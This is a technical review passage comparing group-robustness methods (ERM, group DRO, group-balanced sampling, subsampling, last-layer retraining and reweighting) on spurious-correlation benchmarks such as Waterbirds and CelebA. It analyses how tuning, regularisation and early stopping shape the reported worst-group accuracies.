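Sagawa and colleagues made the first comparison in the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds. On each image data set they tried three strengths of L2 penalty, each with its own learning rate, and kept the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. For group DRO they also tried five non-zero values of the group adjustment C, at one penalty strength. On MultiNLI they used no penalty and trained for three epochs. The worst-group accuracies on test data, in per cent with standard deviations in brackets, were:

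| Data set | ERM | Group-balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

The standard deviations are binomial, so they reflect only the number of test examples in the worst group, not variation between training runs. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so each counts for 0.56 percentage points, and group DRO's 5.6-point lead on CelebA equals a difference of ten photographs.

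If the errors of the two methods were independent, group DRO's lead over group-balanced sampling would be about 1.5 standard deviations on CelebA, 2 on Waterbirds and 6 on MultiNLI. Only the MultiNLI lead is large enough to be convincing from a single training run.

The gains came with somewhat lower average accuracy. On Waterbirds, average accuracy was 97.0% for ERM, 95.1% for group-balanced sampling and 93.5% for group DRO. On CelebA it fell from 94.9% to 92.9% with either remedy. On MultiNLI, group-balanced sampling was worse than ERM on both measures, with an average accuracy of 81.2% against 82.8%. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it overemphasised the rare groups at the expense of the others.

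### Adding subsampling and a larger search

Idrissi and colleagues added group subsampling and a fourth data set, CivilComments. For each method and data set they drew 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and trained five networks with each combination. They did not tune group DRO's step size or search over a group adjustment. Their worst-group accuracies, with standard deviations across the five runs, were:

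| Data set | ERM | Group-balanced sampling | Group subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5 (1.0) | 87.6 (1.6) | 89.1 (1.1) | 87.1 (3.4) |
| CelebA | 79.7 (3.7) | 84.3 (1.8) | 85.6 (2.3) | 86.9 (1.1) |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 (1.2) | 69.6 (1.0) | 68.9 (0.8) | 78.0 (0.7) |
| CivilComments | 61.3 (2.0) | 72.0 (1.9) | 71.8 (1.4) | 69.9 (1.2) |
| Mean of the four | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |

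Group DRO has the highest mean only because of MultiNLI. Over the other three data sets, subsampling has a mean of 82.2%, while group-weighted training and group DRO each have a mean of 81.3%.

Idrissi and colleagues checked the differences with the Alexander-Govern test, which compares several means without assuming equal variances. They found a significant difference among the three remedies at the 5% level only on MultiNLI. But with five runs per method, the test could easily miss a real difference of two or three points.

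The missing group adjustment may partly explain why group DRO scored lower on Waterbirds than in the earlier study, 87.1% against 91.4%. In one experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, the adjustment raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Subsampling did as well as the other remedies on CelebA while using 3.4% of the training images. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the weighting methods make poor use of the extra data. Pretraining may also have made the discarded images less useful.

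### Why the results for ERM disagree

On CelebA, ERM has a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% in the first study and 79.7% in the second, with the same data and type of network. Group DRO therefore appears to improve on ERM by 41 points in the first study and 7 in the second. In both studies, the ERM models were chosen by worst-group validation accuracy, so the selection rule does not explain the gap.

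The most likely cause is the wider search. The best ERM model that Idrissi and colleagues found on CelebA used a weight decay of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 128, and trained for about 40 epochs. Their five best ERM settings all had this weight decay and batch size, with learning rates of 0.0001 or 0.001. Sagawa and colleagues also tried a weight decay of 0.1 on CelebA, but apparently only with a learning rate of 0.00001, the highest at which training seemed stable to them, and ERM reached just 37.8%. Neither paper reports an experiment that changes the learning rate alone, so this explanation is tentative.

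The gap on Waterbirds is also large, at 63.7% against 85.5%. The second study's best ERM model on this dataset used batches of 4 images, compared with 128 in the first study, and trained for about 257 epochs.

These gaps of 32 and 22 points are far larger than any difference between the remedies on the same data sets. A remedy's reported gain over ERM therefore depends heavily on how carefully the researchers tuned ERM. For the same reason, comparisons between methods from different papers are unreliable.

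### Running times

Idrissi and colleagues report 33 minutes per epoch for group-balanced sampling, 5 for subsampling, and 39 for both group DRO and ERM. Group-balanced sampling does the same computation on each example as ERM, so the six-minute gap between them probably comes from differences in batch size or hardware.

The total compute also depends on the number of epochs. Multiplying the epoch at which each best model stopped by the number of examples per epoch gives the approximate number of examples processed. This assumes that an epoch of subsampling is one pass through the retained examples.

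| Data set | Group-balanced sampling | Group subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 14,000 | 39,000 | 29,000 |
| CelebA | 1,009,000 | 45,000 | 2,507,000 |
| MultiNLI | 412,000 | 51,000 | 1,113,000 |
| CivilComments | 807,000 | 163,000 | 1,130,000 |

On the three larger data sets, subsampling needed between 5 and 55 times fewer examples than the other remedies. On Waterbirds it needed the most, because its best model trained for 175 epochs, compared with 3 for group-balanced sampling and 6 for group DRO. But a developer cannot know the best stopping point in advance. Idrissi and colleagues ran every Waterbirds model for 360 epochs, and over a fixed number of epochs subsampling takes much less compute.

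### Deep feature reweighting

Retraining only the last layer takes even less compute. It should work if ERM already learns the features that a good classifier needs. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this with a ResNet-50 trained on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. The network's worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4%, but with the test backgrounds replaced by plain grey, it reached 94% on the harder of the two bird types. A network trained on grey backgrounds from the start reached 95.5%.

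The first network could therefore recognise the birds, but it relied too much on the background when both were visible. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) attributes this to the last layer, which gives the spurious features too much weight.

The Waterbirds network had learned general visual features in pretraining, which might account for the result. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a harder object, such as a coat or a car, in the bottom half. The digit was the spurious attribute. When it matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a linear classifier on the network's features could identify the harder object almost as well as a network trained without the digit. When the match was perfect, the classifier did less well on cars and trucks,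 the hardest objects.

Their method, deep feature reweighting, has five steps:

1. Train the whole network by ERM, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the features fixed.
3. Take a set of held-out examples with group labels, normally the validation set. Keep the whole of the smallest group and an equal number of random examples from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to this subset by logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the parameters to the loss and sets many of them to zero.
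5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets, and average the parameters.

This is group subsampling applied to the last layer, with repeated draws to reduce the variance. The only setting to tune is the strength of the L1 penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer on one half of the validation set, chose the penalty on the other half, and then refitted on the whole set. They found that held-out data worked significantly better than reusing the training data.

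Averaged over five runs, deep feature reweighting had a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds (ERM had 74.9%), 88.3% on CelebA (46.9%), 74.7% on MultiNLI (65.9%) and 70.1% on CivilComments (55.6%). The ERM results come from the same experiments, but the paper's figures for subsampling and group DRO match those in earlier papers, so comparisons with those two methods use networks from different experiments.

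The balanced Waterbirds validation set gives this method a considerable advantage. It contains 133 waterbirds on land, so each balanced subset has 532 images, compared with 224 for group subsampling on the training set.

### Comparing the methods on the last layer

Holstege and colleagues compared all three remedies on the last layer. They trained each network by ERM and then refitted its last layer by each method, so the methods shared the same features. They repeated this with five networks per data set. The worst-group accuracies, with standard errors in brackets, were:

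| Data set | Group-weighted ERM | Group subsampling | Group DRO | Deep feature reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 82.6 (1.2) | 81.9 (1.5) | 84.3 (0.4) | 82.3 (0.7) |
| CelebA | 85.7 (0.5) | 87.6 (0.3) | 85.3 (0.6) | 81.0 (0.9) |
| MultiNLI (two labels) | 72.1 (0.8) | 73.1 (1.1) | 75.7 (0.6) | 78.2 (0.3) |

A standard error over five runs is less than half the corresponding standard deviation, so these error bars look narrower than those of Idrissi and colleagues for the same variation. Group DRO's lead on Waterbirds is still within the noise. On CelebA, subsampling leads the other two remedies by about three standard errors.

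Holstege and colleagues used a skewed validation set for Waterbirds, so their figures are not comparable with those of the other two studies. The set had only about 14 images of waterbirds on land, so a balanced subset for deep feature reweighting would contain about 56 images instead of 532. The smaller subset probably explains much of the drop from 92.9% to 82.3%, although the underlying networks also differed.

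The results only partly support the advice to use held-out data. Deep feature reweighting fits the last layer on validation data, while the other three methods fit it on training data. It was clearly better than ordinary subsampling on MultiNLI, no different on Waterbirds and worse on CelebA.

### Searching for better weights

Holstege and colleagues used the same set-up to test their argument that the standard weights are too large for small samples. Their method searches for better weights at two levels. Let p be the list of group weights, which sum to one. The inner level fits the last layer θ to the training data with these weights, and the outer level looks for the weights that give the lowest loss on validation data:

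$$\min_p\;L_{\text{val}}\big(\hat\theta(p)\big),\qquad \hat\theta(p)=\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta,p)$$

Trying every combination of weights would take too long, so the search follows the gradient of the validation loss with respect to p. This requires knowing how the fitted parameters respond to a small change in the weights. At the fitted parameters, the gradient of the training loss is zero, and it must remain zero after the weights change and the last layer is refitted. Differentiating this condition gives

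$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dp}=-H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial p}$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to θ. The search starts from the standard weights. In each of 100 or 200 rounds it refits the last layer, computes the gradient and multiplies each weight by an exponential factor, much as group DRO does. It finally returns the weights with the lowest validation loss. The method is practical for a last layer, but for a whole network H would have a row and a column for each of millions of parameters, and every round would require retraining the network.

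For subsampling, the search adjusts the fraction of each group to keep, but always keeps all of the smallest group. For group-weighted ERM, subsampling and deep feature reweighting, the outer level minimises the average validation loss with all groups weighted equally. For group DRO, it minimises the validation loss of the worst group.

The version for group DRO also changes the method. It fits the last layer with an ordinary group-weighted loss and uses the worst-group objective only to choose the weights, so it is better described as group-weighted ERM with weights chosen to help the worst group. In theory this can work as well as group DRO, because the last layer's loss is convex and some fixed set of weights therefore leads to the group DRO solution.

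The search changed worst-group accuracy as follows:

| Data set | Group-weighted ERM | Group subsampling | Group DRO | Deep feature reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 82.6 to 85.4 | 81.9 to 85.5 | 84.3 to 88.5 | 82.3 to 84.0 |
| CelebA | 85.7 to 87.0 | 87.6 to 83.3 | 85.3 to 89.7 | 81.0 to 81.2 |
| MultiNLI (two labels) | 72.1 to 76.1 | 73.1 to 74.2 | 75.7 to 76.4 | 78.2 to 79.7 |

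With subsampling on CelebA, worst-group accuracy dropped by 4.3 points, while balanced accuracy rose slightly from 89.1% to 89.2%. The drop shows the effect of the outer objective, since the search was set up to minimise average loss, not worst-group loss.

Holstege and colleagues tested five methods, including one that works without group labels on the training data, on three data sets. In 12 of the 15 cases, the search for new weights significantly improved the measure it was meant to improve, at the 10% level. They kept the L1 penalties tuned for the standard weights, which may have put the new weights at a disadvantage. On the other hand, the search makes more use of the group labels in the validation set than ordinary tuning does.

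The gains were largest on Waterbirds, the smallest data set, as their theory predicts. They also repeated the experiment for group-weighted ERM on fractions of CelebA. The gain was greatest with about 10% of the data. It was smaller with 5%, probably because the validation set was then too small to guide the search.

### Weights for individual examples

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, search for one weight per example instead of one per group. They set aside a random part of the training set, for example 10%, and train the network on the rest by ERM. They then refit the last layer on the examples they set aside, which need no group labels. They use half of the validation set, with group labels, to choose the weights and the other half to select the final model.

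For each example, the method estimates how a slightly larger weight would change the loss on group g of the guiding data:

$$\frac{dL_g}{dw_i}=-\nabla L_g(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

Statisticians call this quantity an influence function. A negative value means that more weight on example i would reduce the group's loss. The method uses group DRO's exponential weights to combine the estimates across groups, then adjusts the example weights and refits the last layer.

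Group-robust sample reweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, 87.0% on CelebA, 78.5% on MultiNLI and 71.7% on CivilComments. With a less exact gradient that omits the matrix H⁻¹, the figures fell to 87.5%, 86.3%, 74.7% and 68.9% respectively.

In the best models, the weights of the minority groups had increased, but the total weights of the groups were not equal. Weights also varied widely within groups. One of the highest-weighted Waterbirds images had a background that mixed land and water but was labelled as water. A method that relied on that label would have treated the image as an ordinary waterbird on water.

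#### Copied and rerun baselines

Qiao and colleagues report a mean of 82.5% over the four data sets for their method, compared with 82.0% for group DRO and 81.5% for deep feature reweighting. However, their figures for group DRO, group-balanced sampling and deep feature reweighting match those in earlier papers, and the only rival they say they reimplemented is MAPLE, an earlier method for learning example weights. Half a point between networks from different laboratories is weak evidence that their method is better, given how much the results for ERM vary.

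*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) compares a method that needs no group labels with deep feature reweighting. The method sorts the training images into clusters, generates new images for the rare clusters with a diffusion model, and refits the last layer on a balanced set of generated images. It reached 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA. The main comparison uses copied results for deep feature reweighting, 92.9% and 88.3%. Luo, Zhao and Liu got lower results, 89.7% and 62.8%, when they ran a simplified version of deep feature reweighting with the original validation images.

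Their version of deep feature reweighting used a single random subset and no L1 penalty. A balanced subset of the CelebA validation set has only 728 images, fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, so the penalty and averaging over several subsets probably matter a great deal. The method now has three published worst-group accuracies on CelebA: 88.3%, 81.0% and 62.8%.

Copying figures can also introduce errors. Luo and colleagues list group DRO at 89.9% on Waterbirds and attribute the figure to the original paper, but Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4% there.

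### Group DRO's lead on MultiNLI

On MultiNLI, group DRO beat group-balanced sampling by 12.9 points in the first study and by 8.4 in the second. In the third study, which used only two labels and trained only the last layer, group DRO beat subsampling by 2.6 points and group-weighted ERM by 3.6.

Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that negation words occur in so little of the data that a classifier must learn other features to do well, even under ERM. In their view, balancing the groups is a drastic way to remove a mild correlation, and its drawbacks cancel out the benefit. Subsampling discards most of the data, and they argue that group-balanced sampling has a similar effect when training stops early. They see group DRO as more flexible because it gives extra weight only to groups with high losses. They illustrate this with one sentence pair that only the group DRO network classified correctly,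 but they describe the example as cherry-picked.

The group sizes support the idea that equal weights are too drastic. Pairs with a negation word make up 7% of the training data, but equal group weights give them half the total weight.

The loss of data seems less important. Subsampling keeps only 2.3% of the largest group, while the best group-balanced model trained for two epochs, enough to draw about 64% of that group at least once. Yet worst-group accuracy was 68.9% with subsampling and 69.6% with group-balanced sampling. The gap should have been much larger if the loss of data were the main problem.

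Group-robust sample reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on features learned by ERM, reached 78.5% on MultiNLI, about the same as group DRO achieved by training the whole network. The ERM features are therefore good enough to match group DRO on this benchmark. Deep feature reweighting, which also retrains only the last layer but balances the groups exactly, reached 74.7%. Much of the difference between the two last-layer methods may come from how they weight the groups, but they also used different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of weighting.

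The conjecture does not extend to CivilComments, where group DRO came last of the three remedies even though the attribute is again only mildly informative. There, 16.4% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest. One possible reason for the result is that mentions of identities, unlike negation words, are common. They appear in 40% of comments, so equal group weights raise the share of such comments only to 50%.

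### The ranking on Waterbirds and CelebA

On Waterbirds, group DRO ranked highest in the first and third studies and lowest of the three remedies in the second. On CelebA, it ranked highest in the first two studies and lowest in the third. The studies differ in tuning, use of the group adjustment and how much of the network they train, so the cause of these reversals is unclear, and chance could account for several of them.

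The error bars in the second and third studies understate the uncertainty because they measure only the variation between training runs. All five runs use the same test images, so repeating the training does not reduce the error from a small test group. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 86.9% on that group has a binomial standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Idrissi and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.1 points for that figure. Their three remedies differ on CelebA by only 2.6 points, or about five photographs.

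Waterbirds has 642 test images in each of its two waterbird groups, so the binomial standard deviation falls to about 1.3 points at an accuracy of 88%. In the second study, the three remedies differ by 2.0 points on these groups. Comparing two methods image by image would remove some of this noise, since both classify the same images, but the published tables give only the totals.

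## How results depend on regularisation, training length and other settings

The accuracies in the benchmark comparisons come from the best settings each team found. With other settings, the same remedy may do no better than ERM.

### Weight decay and early stopping

In their 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM and group DRO in three ways. The standard runs used the usual L2 penalty of 0.0001 for images and none for text, and lasted 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. The second set raised the penalty to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The third kept the standard settings but stopped after one epoch for images and three for text. The worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were:

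| Regularisation | Data set | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
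| | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, both methods fitted almost every training example, so group DRO had almost no training loss left to redistribute. Group DRO's 17-point lead on Waterbirds is an exception that the paper does not explain.

For the worst group under group DRO on CelebA, the gap between training and test accuracy was 59 points with standard settings and 7 with the strong penalty. Once the gap is small, a group's test accuracy depends mainly on which training examples the model gets wrong. The regularised ERM network on Waterbirds misclassified 36 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, which lowered its average training accuracy by only 0.75 points. Errors in such a small group barely affect the average loss that ERM minimises, whereas group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group, whatever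 its size. Regularisation therefore helped group DRO but made ERM worse.

Early stopping had a similar effect: group DRO's average test accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than ERM's. Some early-stopped models had lower accuracy on training data than on test data, possibly because the training figures cover an epoch in which the network was still improving.

For BERT on MultiNLI, only early stopping improved worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalty strengths between 0.01 and 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than with no penalty.

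The experiments with a strong penalty also used a lower learning rate: 0.00001, down from 0.001 on Waterbirds and 0.0001 on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues adjusted the two together because the penalty interacts with batch normalisation, so the table shows the combined effect of both changes. Later tuned results on CelebA showed that a strong penalty does not necessarily harm ERM at a higher learning rate.

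### When the group adjustment helps

The strong penalty did not narrow the gap between training and test accuracy equally for every group. On Waterbirds, the smallest group still had a gap of 15.4 points. Its test accuracy was 84.6%, so the network must have classified all 56 of the group's training images correctly. A different group had the lowest training accuracy, 97.5%. Ordinary group DRO sets its weights from training losses alone, so it probably gave too little weight to the group that did worst on test images.

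The group adjustment, which adds C/√n_g to each group's training loss, had the following effect on test accuracy:

| Data set | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.6% to 90.5% | 96.6% to 93.7% |
| CelebA | 86.7% to 87.8% | 93.5% to 93.4% |

On Waterbirds, C = 2 gave the best worst-group validation accuracy and brought the accuracies of the four groups close together. C = 4 overcorrected, raising accuracy for waterbirds on land but lowering it for landbirds on land, by far the largest group.

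The gain on CelebA is about two photographs in the smallest test group. Sagawa and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the penalty, which had already made the gaps more similar across groups. CelebA's groups are also larger, so with C = 2 the adjustments for the smallest and largest groups differ by only 0.05, compared with 0.23 on Waterbirds. The adjustment also helped when training was stopped early, but its effect is harder to study there because the group losses have not yet settled.

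### Training without early stopping

Idrissi and colleagues tested how much each remedy depends on regularisation. They discarded every model with a weight decay above 0.0001, the lowest value in their search, and did not allow early stopping. Averaged over the four benchmarks, worst-group accuracy changed as follows:

| Method | All settings allowed | Weak regularisation only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
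| ERM | 73.5% | 64.1% | −9.4 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 78.4% | 66.4% | −12.0 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 77.3% | −1.5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 70.2% | −10.3 |

Subsampling was almost unaffected and ended 7 points ahead of group DRO. This is what the maximum-margin argument predicts for interpolating linear models.

Only about 10 of each method's 50 random combinations had the lowest weight decay, so some of the drop in performance may come from a smaller search. The smaller search cannot explain the difference between the methods, because subsampling lost just as many candidates. But the ablation restricts weight decay and early stopping together, so it does not show how much each contributes.

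Idrissi and colleagues averaged the training curves of the five best settings for each method and data set. Worst-group test accuracy tended to peak early and then decline under group-balanced sampling and group DRO, which suggests that early stopping is useful. Accuracy was steadier under subsampling, most clearly on Waterbirds. Every method still had a gap between training and test accuracy, so subsampling did not prevent overfitting altogether.

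### Why weights help early in training

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studied the early phase of training on handwritten digits. Two digits had 100 training images each and two had 10 each. Under ordinary training, a small network separated the two common digits by step 40, the common from the rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other by step 183. When each class was weighted by the inverse of its frequency, the network had made balanced progress on all three distinctions by step 70.

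Their mathematical model treats each image's features as free parameters and uses the squared loss. Each distinction has a singular value σ, which measures how much of the variation in the labels it accounts for, and training learns it at a time proportional to 1/σ. If the common classes are R times as large as the rare ones, the singular value for telling the common classes apart is √R times the one for telling the rare classes apart. The last distinction therefore takes √R times as long to learn as the first:

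$$\frac{T_{\text{last}}}{T_{\text{first}}}=\sqrt{R}\ \text{ without weights},\qquad \frac{T_{\text{last}}}{T_{\text{first}}}=\frac{\sqrt{2(R+1)}}{\sqrt{R}+1}\ \text{ with weights}$$

The second formula applies to weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency. With R = 10, the ratio falls from 3.2 to 1.13, and it never exceeds √2, however rare the small classes are. Training eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights.

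This explains how weights can have a strong effect early in training and none at convergence. But the model concerns classes, not groups within a class, and it describes only the order in which a network fits its training data, so it does not explain why accuracy on new minority examples should fall later.

### How far early stopping resembles subsampling

Idrissi and colleagues point out that group-balanced sampling, if stopped early, never draws some of the majority examples. A given example in a group of size N has probability 1 − 1/N of being missed by one draw from that group, and (1 − 1/N)^k of being missed by k draws. The expected number of distinct examples drawn is therefore

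$$N\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^k\right)$$

They calculate that their best CelebA model saw only 44% of the majority examples and conclude that this amounts to subsampling. That figure corresponds to one epoch of draws, but the paper lists 6.2 epochs for the model, which gives about 97%. Applying the formula to the best group-balanced model on each data set gives:

| Data set | Epochs | Largest group drawn at least once | Largest group kept by subsampling | Draws per example in the smallest group |
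|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.0 | 64% | 1.6% | 64 |
| CelebA | 6.2 | 97% | 1.9% | 182 |
| MultiNLI | 2.0 | 64% | 2.3% | 45 |
| CivilComments | 3.0 | 74% | 8.6% | 16 |

The resemblance is loose because even a short run uses most of the largest group. Repeating rare examples also cannot by itself explain why balanced sampling deteriorates, because the best subsampling model on Waterbirds repeated each image of a waterbird on land about 175 times. But that model repeated the majority images it kept just as often, whereas balanced sampling repeats the same rare images alongside a changing selection of common ones.

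### How wide the range of good settings is

A developer who can afford only a few training runs needs a method that works under many settings. Idrissi and colleagues report the difference in worst-group accuracy between the best and fifth-best of the 50 combinations, in percentage points:

| Data set | ERM | Group-balanced sampling | Group subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
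| CelebA | 5.4 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| MultiNLI | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| CivilComments | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Across the best tenth of settings, the range averages 3.6 points for ERM and about 1.5 for each remedy. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that methods that use group labels are less sensitive to their settings. The three remedies are equally sensitive by this measure, but it excludes the weakly regularised settings in which balanced sampling and group DRO collapse.

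Learning rate seemed to matter most, because the five best settings often shared the same value. On all four data sets, the best models used a rate of 0.00001 with group-balanced sampling and 0.0001 with subsampling. The best rate for group DRO varied from 0.00001 on both image data sets to 0.0001 on MultiNLI and 0.001 on CivilComments. Since 0.00001 was the lowest rate in the search, group-balanced sampling might have done better with a lower one. The five best settings for group-balanced sampling also used more weight decay than those for subsampling, typically by a factor of 6 to 40.

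Group DRO did not always need strong weight decay. Its best CelebA model used the weakest weight decay, 0.0001, but training was stopped after about 15 of the 60 epochs. Early stopping appears to have provided most of the regularisation there.

Two studies found that such settings have large effects when networks are trained without group labels. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that the learning rate can change accuracy on an unbiased test set by up to about 50%, with high rates doing better. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter updates. On the four benchmarks, networks trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, had significantly better worst-group accuracy than those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent.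 Idrissi and colleagues used gradient descent for images and a variant of Adam for text, so their ERM baseline on images might have been stronger with a different optimiser.

Finding good settings also requires enough minority examples in the validation set. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared group DRO, deep feature reweighting and several other methods on small image data sets whose validation data were as skewed as the training data. The validation sets contained so few minority examples that tuning became unreliable. This particularly affects methods that must stop at the right epoch, because a few validation images can determine which epoch looks best.

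### The step size in group DRO

Idrissi and colleagues fixed group DRO's step size η_q at 0.1 but varied the batch size from 2 to 128. An epoch on Waterbirds has about 37 updates with batches of 128 and 1,200 with batches of 4, so the same step size can move the group weights much further per epoch when batches are small. Varying the batch size therefore changed the speed of reweighting indirectly, but their search cannot show how sensitive group DRO is to η_q because they never varied it.

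*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes group DRO as highly sensitive to random initialisation and to noisy minority examples early in training. The paper's training procedure therefore keeps the group weights equal for the first few epochs. This makes sense because the weights accumulate past losses, including misleading early ones.

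### Weighting the loss or changing the sampling

Loss weighting and group-balanced sampling have the same expected gradient, but An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, show that they can behave differently at the same learning rate. Their example has one parameter and two groups. The loss has two local minima, and near each minimum only one group has a non-zero gradient. Suppose that a group has a target share a and a training share f, so that its weight is w = a/f, and that each step uses one example. Training stays near that group's minimum, in the sense that the expected squared distance does not grow, if the learning rate η satisfies

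$$\eta\le 2\ \text{ with sampling},\qquad \eta\le\frac{2}{w}\ \text{ with loss weighting}$$

The second limit is stricter for a rare group because its gradient is usually absent and occasionally very large. In one simulation, the group with the better minimum made up 10% of the training data and 60% of the target distribution, so its weight was 6 and the limit was 0.33. At a learning rate of 0.5, training with loss weights left the better minimum and settled in the worse one, while training with sampling stayed in the better one.

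The weight of 21.4 for waterbirds on land would reduce the limit from 2 to 0.09. Mini-batches make the difference much smaller because they average out some of the noise. With batches of 128, the same calculation gives limits of 7.8 for sampling and 4.8 for loss weighting. The choice between sampling and loss weighting therefore matters most with small batches and very rare groups.

An and colleagues also ran experiments on two tables of real data, neither of which is one of the group benchmarks. They trained a small network on 4,640 positive and 36,548 negative cases to predict which bank customers would take out a deposit. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.928 with no correction, 0.931 with loss weighting and 0.952 with oversampling of the rare class. Every method used the default optimiser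 settings, so this result may partly reflect an unsuitable learning rate for loss weighting. In a regression on house prices, the mean squared error was 12% to 15% lower with resampling than with loss weighting.

### The random subset in subsampling

Idrissi and colleagues drew a new subset for each of their five subsampling runs, so their error bars include variation from the choice of majority examples. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy averaged 1.4 points over the four data sets for subsampling and 1.6 for balanced sampling, so the choice of subset added no visible instability. Stromberg and colleagues found greater variation, but five runs per data set are too few to resolve the disagreement.

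### The size of the weights and the L1 penalty

*Thumb on the Scale* derives the best weight for last-layer retraining with two classes. Let π be the rare class's share of the data and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. If the common class has a weight of 1, the weight on the rare class that equalises the two error rates is

$$\rho=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

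The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, that ratio is 4, but the best weight is 7. The formula requires δ < 2π, so a class-balanced subset must contain more examples than there are features. Otherwise, no finite weight equalises the errors. The derivation assumes normally distributed features and the squared loss, but in experiments on CelebA with straight hair as the label, the best weight also increased as the number of examples fell.

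This is the opposite of what Holstege and colleagues advise for small samples, but they aim to minimise the average test loss. *Thumb on the Scale* instead minimises the error of the worse class, even though this increases the error on the common class.

Group weights also interact with the L1 penalty on the last layer. Holstege and colleagues showed this for one method, group-weighted ERM, on one data set, Waterbirds. As they varied the penalty, both balanced and worst-group accuracy changed less when they searched for the best group weights than when they used the standard ones. They suggest that better weights compensate for a poorly chosen penalty, since the weights and the penalty both affect the balance between bias and variance.

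### Removing or repeating examples to balance classes

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, compared removing examples, repeating examples and weighting the loss under the same settings. They balanced classes instead of groups and deliberately trained without early stopping. They used ConvNeXt-V2, a newer network than ResNet-50, for images and BERT for text.

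On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under both repetition and loss weighting collapsed during training, until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfitted the small group within the rare class, such as blond men, because training gave each example in that group so much influence. Carefully tuned early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse. The collapse agrees with the decline that Idrissi and colleagues saw under group balancing, and it occurred with a different network and standard settings.

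Removing examples from the common class helped on CelebA but did harm on Waterbirds. The two data sets differ in where their small groups are:

| Data set | Small group | Its class | Examples before and after removal | Share of the data before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond men | Rare | 1,387 and 1,387 | 0.9% and 2.9% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | Common | 184 and about 56 | 3.8% and 2.5% |

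Class balancing on CelebA keeps every blond man and triples their share of the training data. On Waterbirds it discards most of the landbirds on water. Group subsampling also cuts this group to 56 images, but it cuts landbirds on land to the same number, so the background no longer predicts the label.

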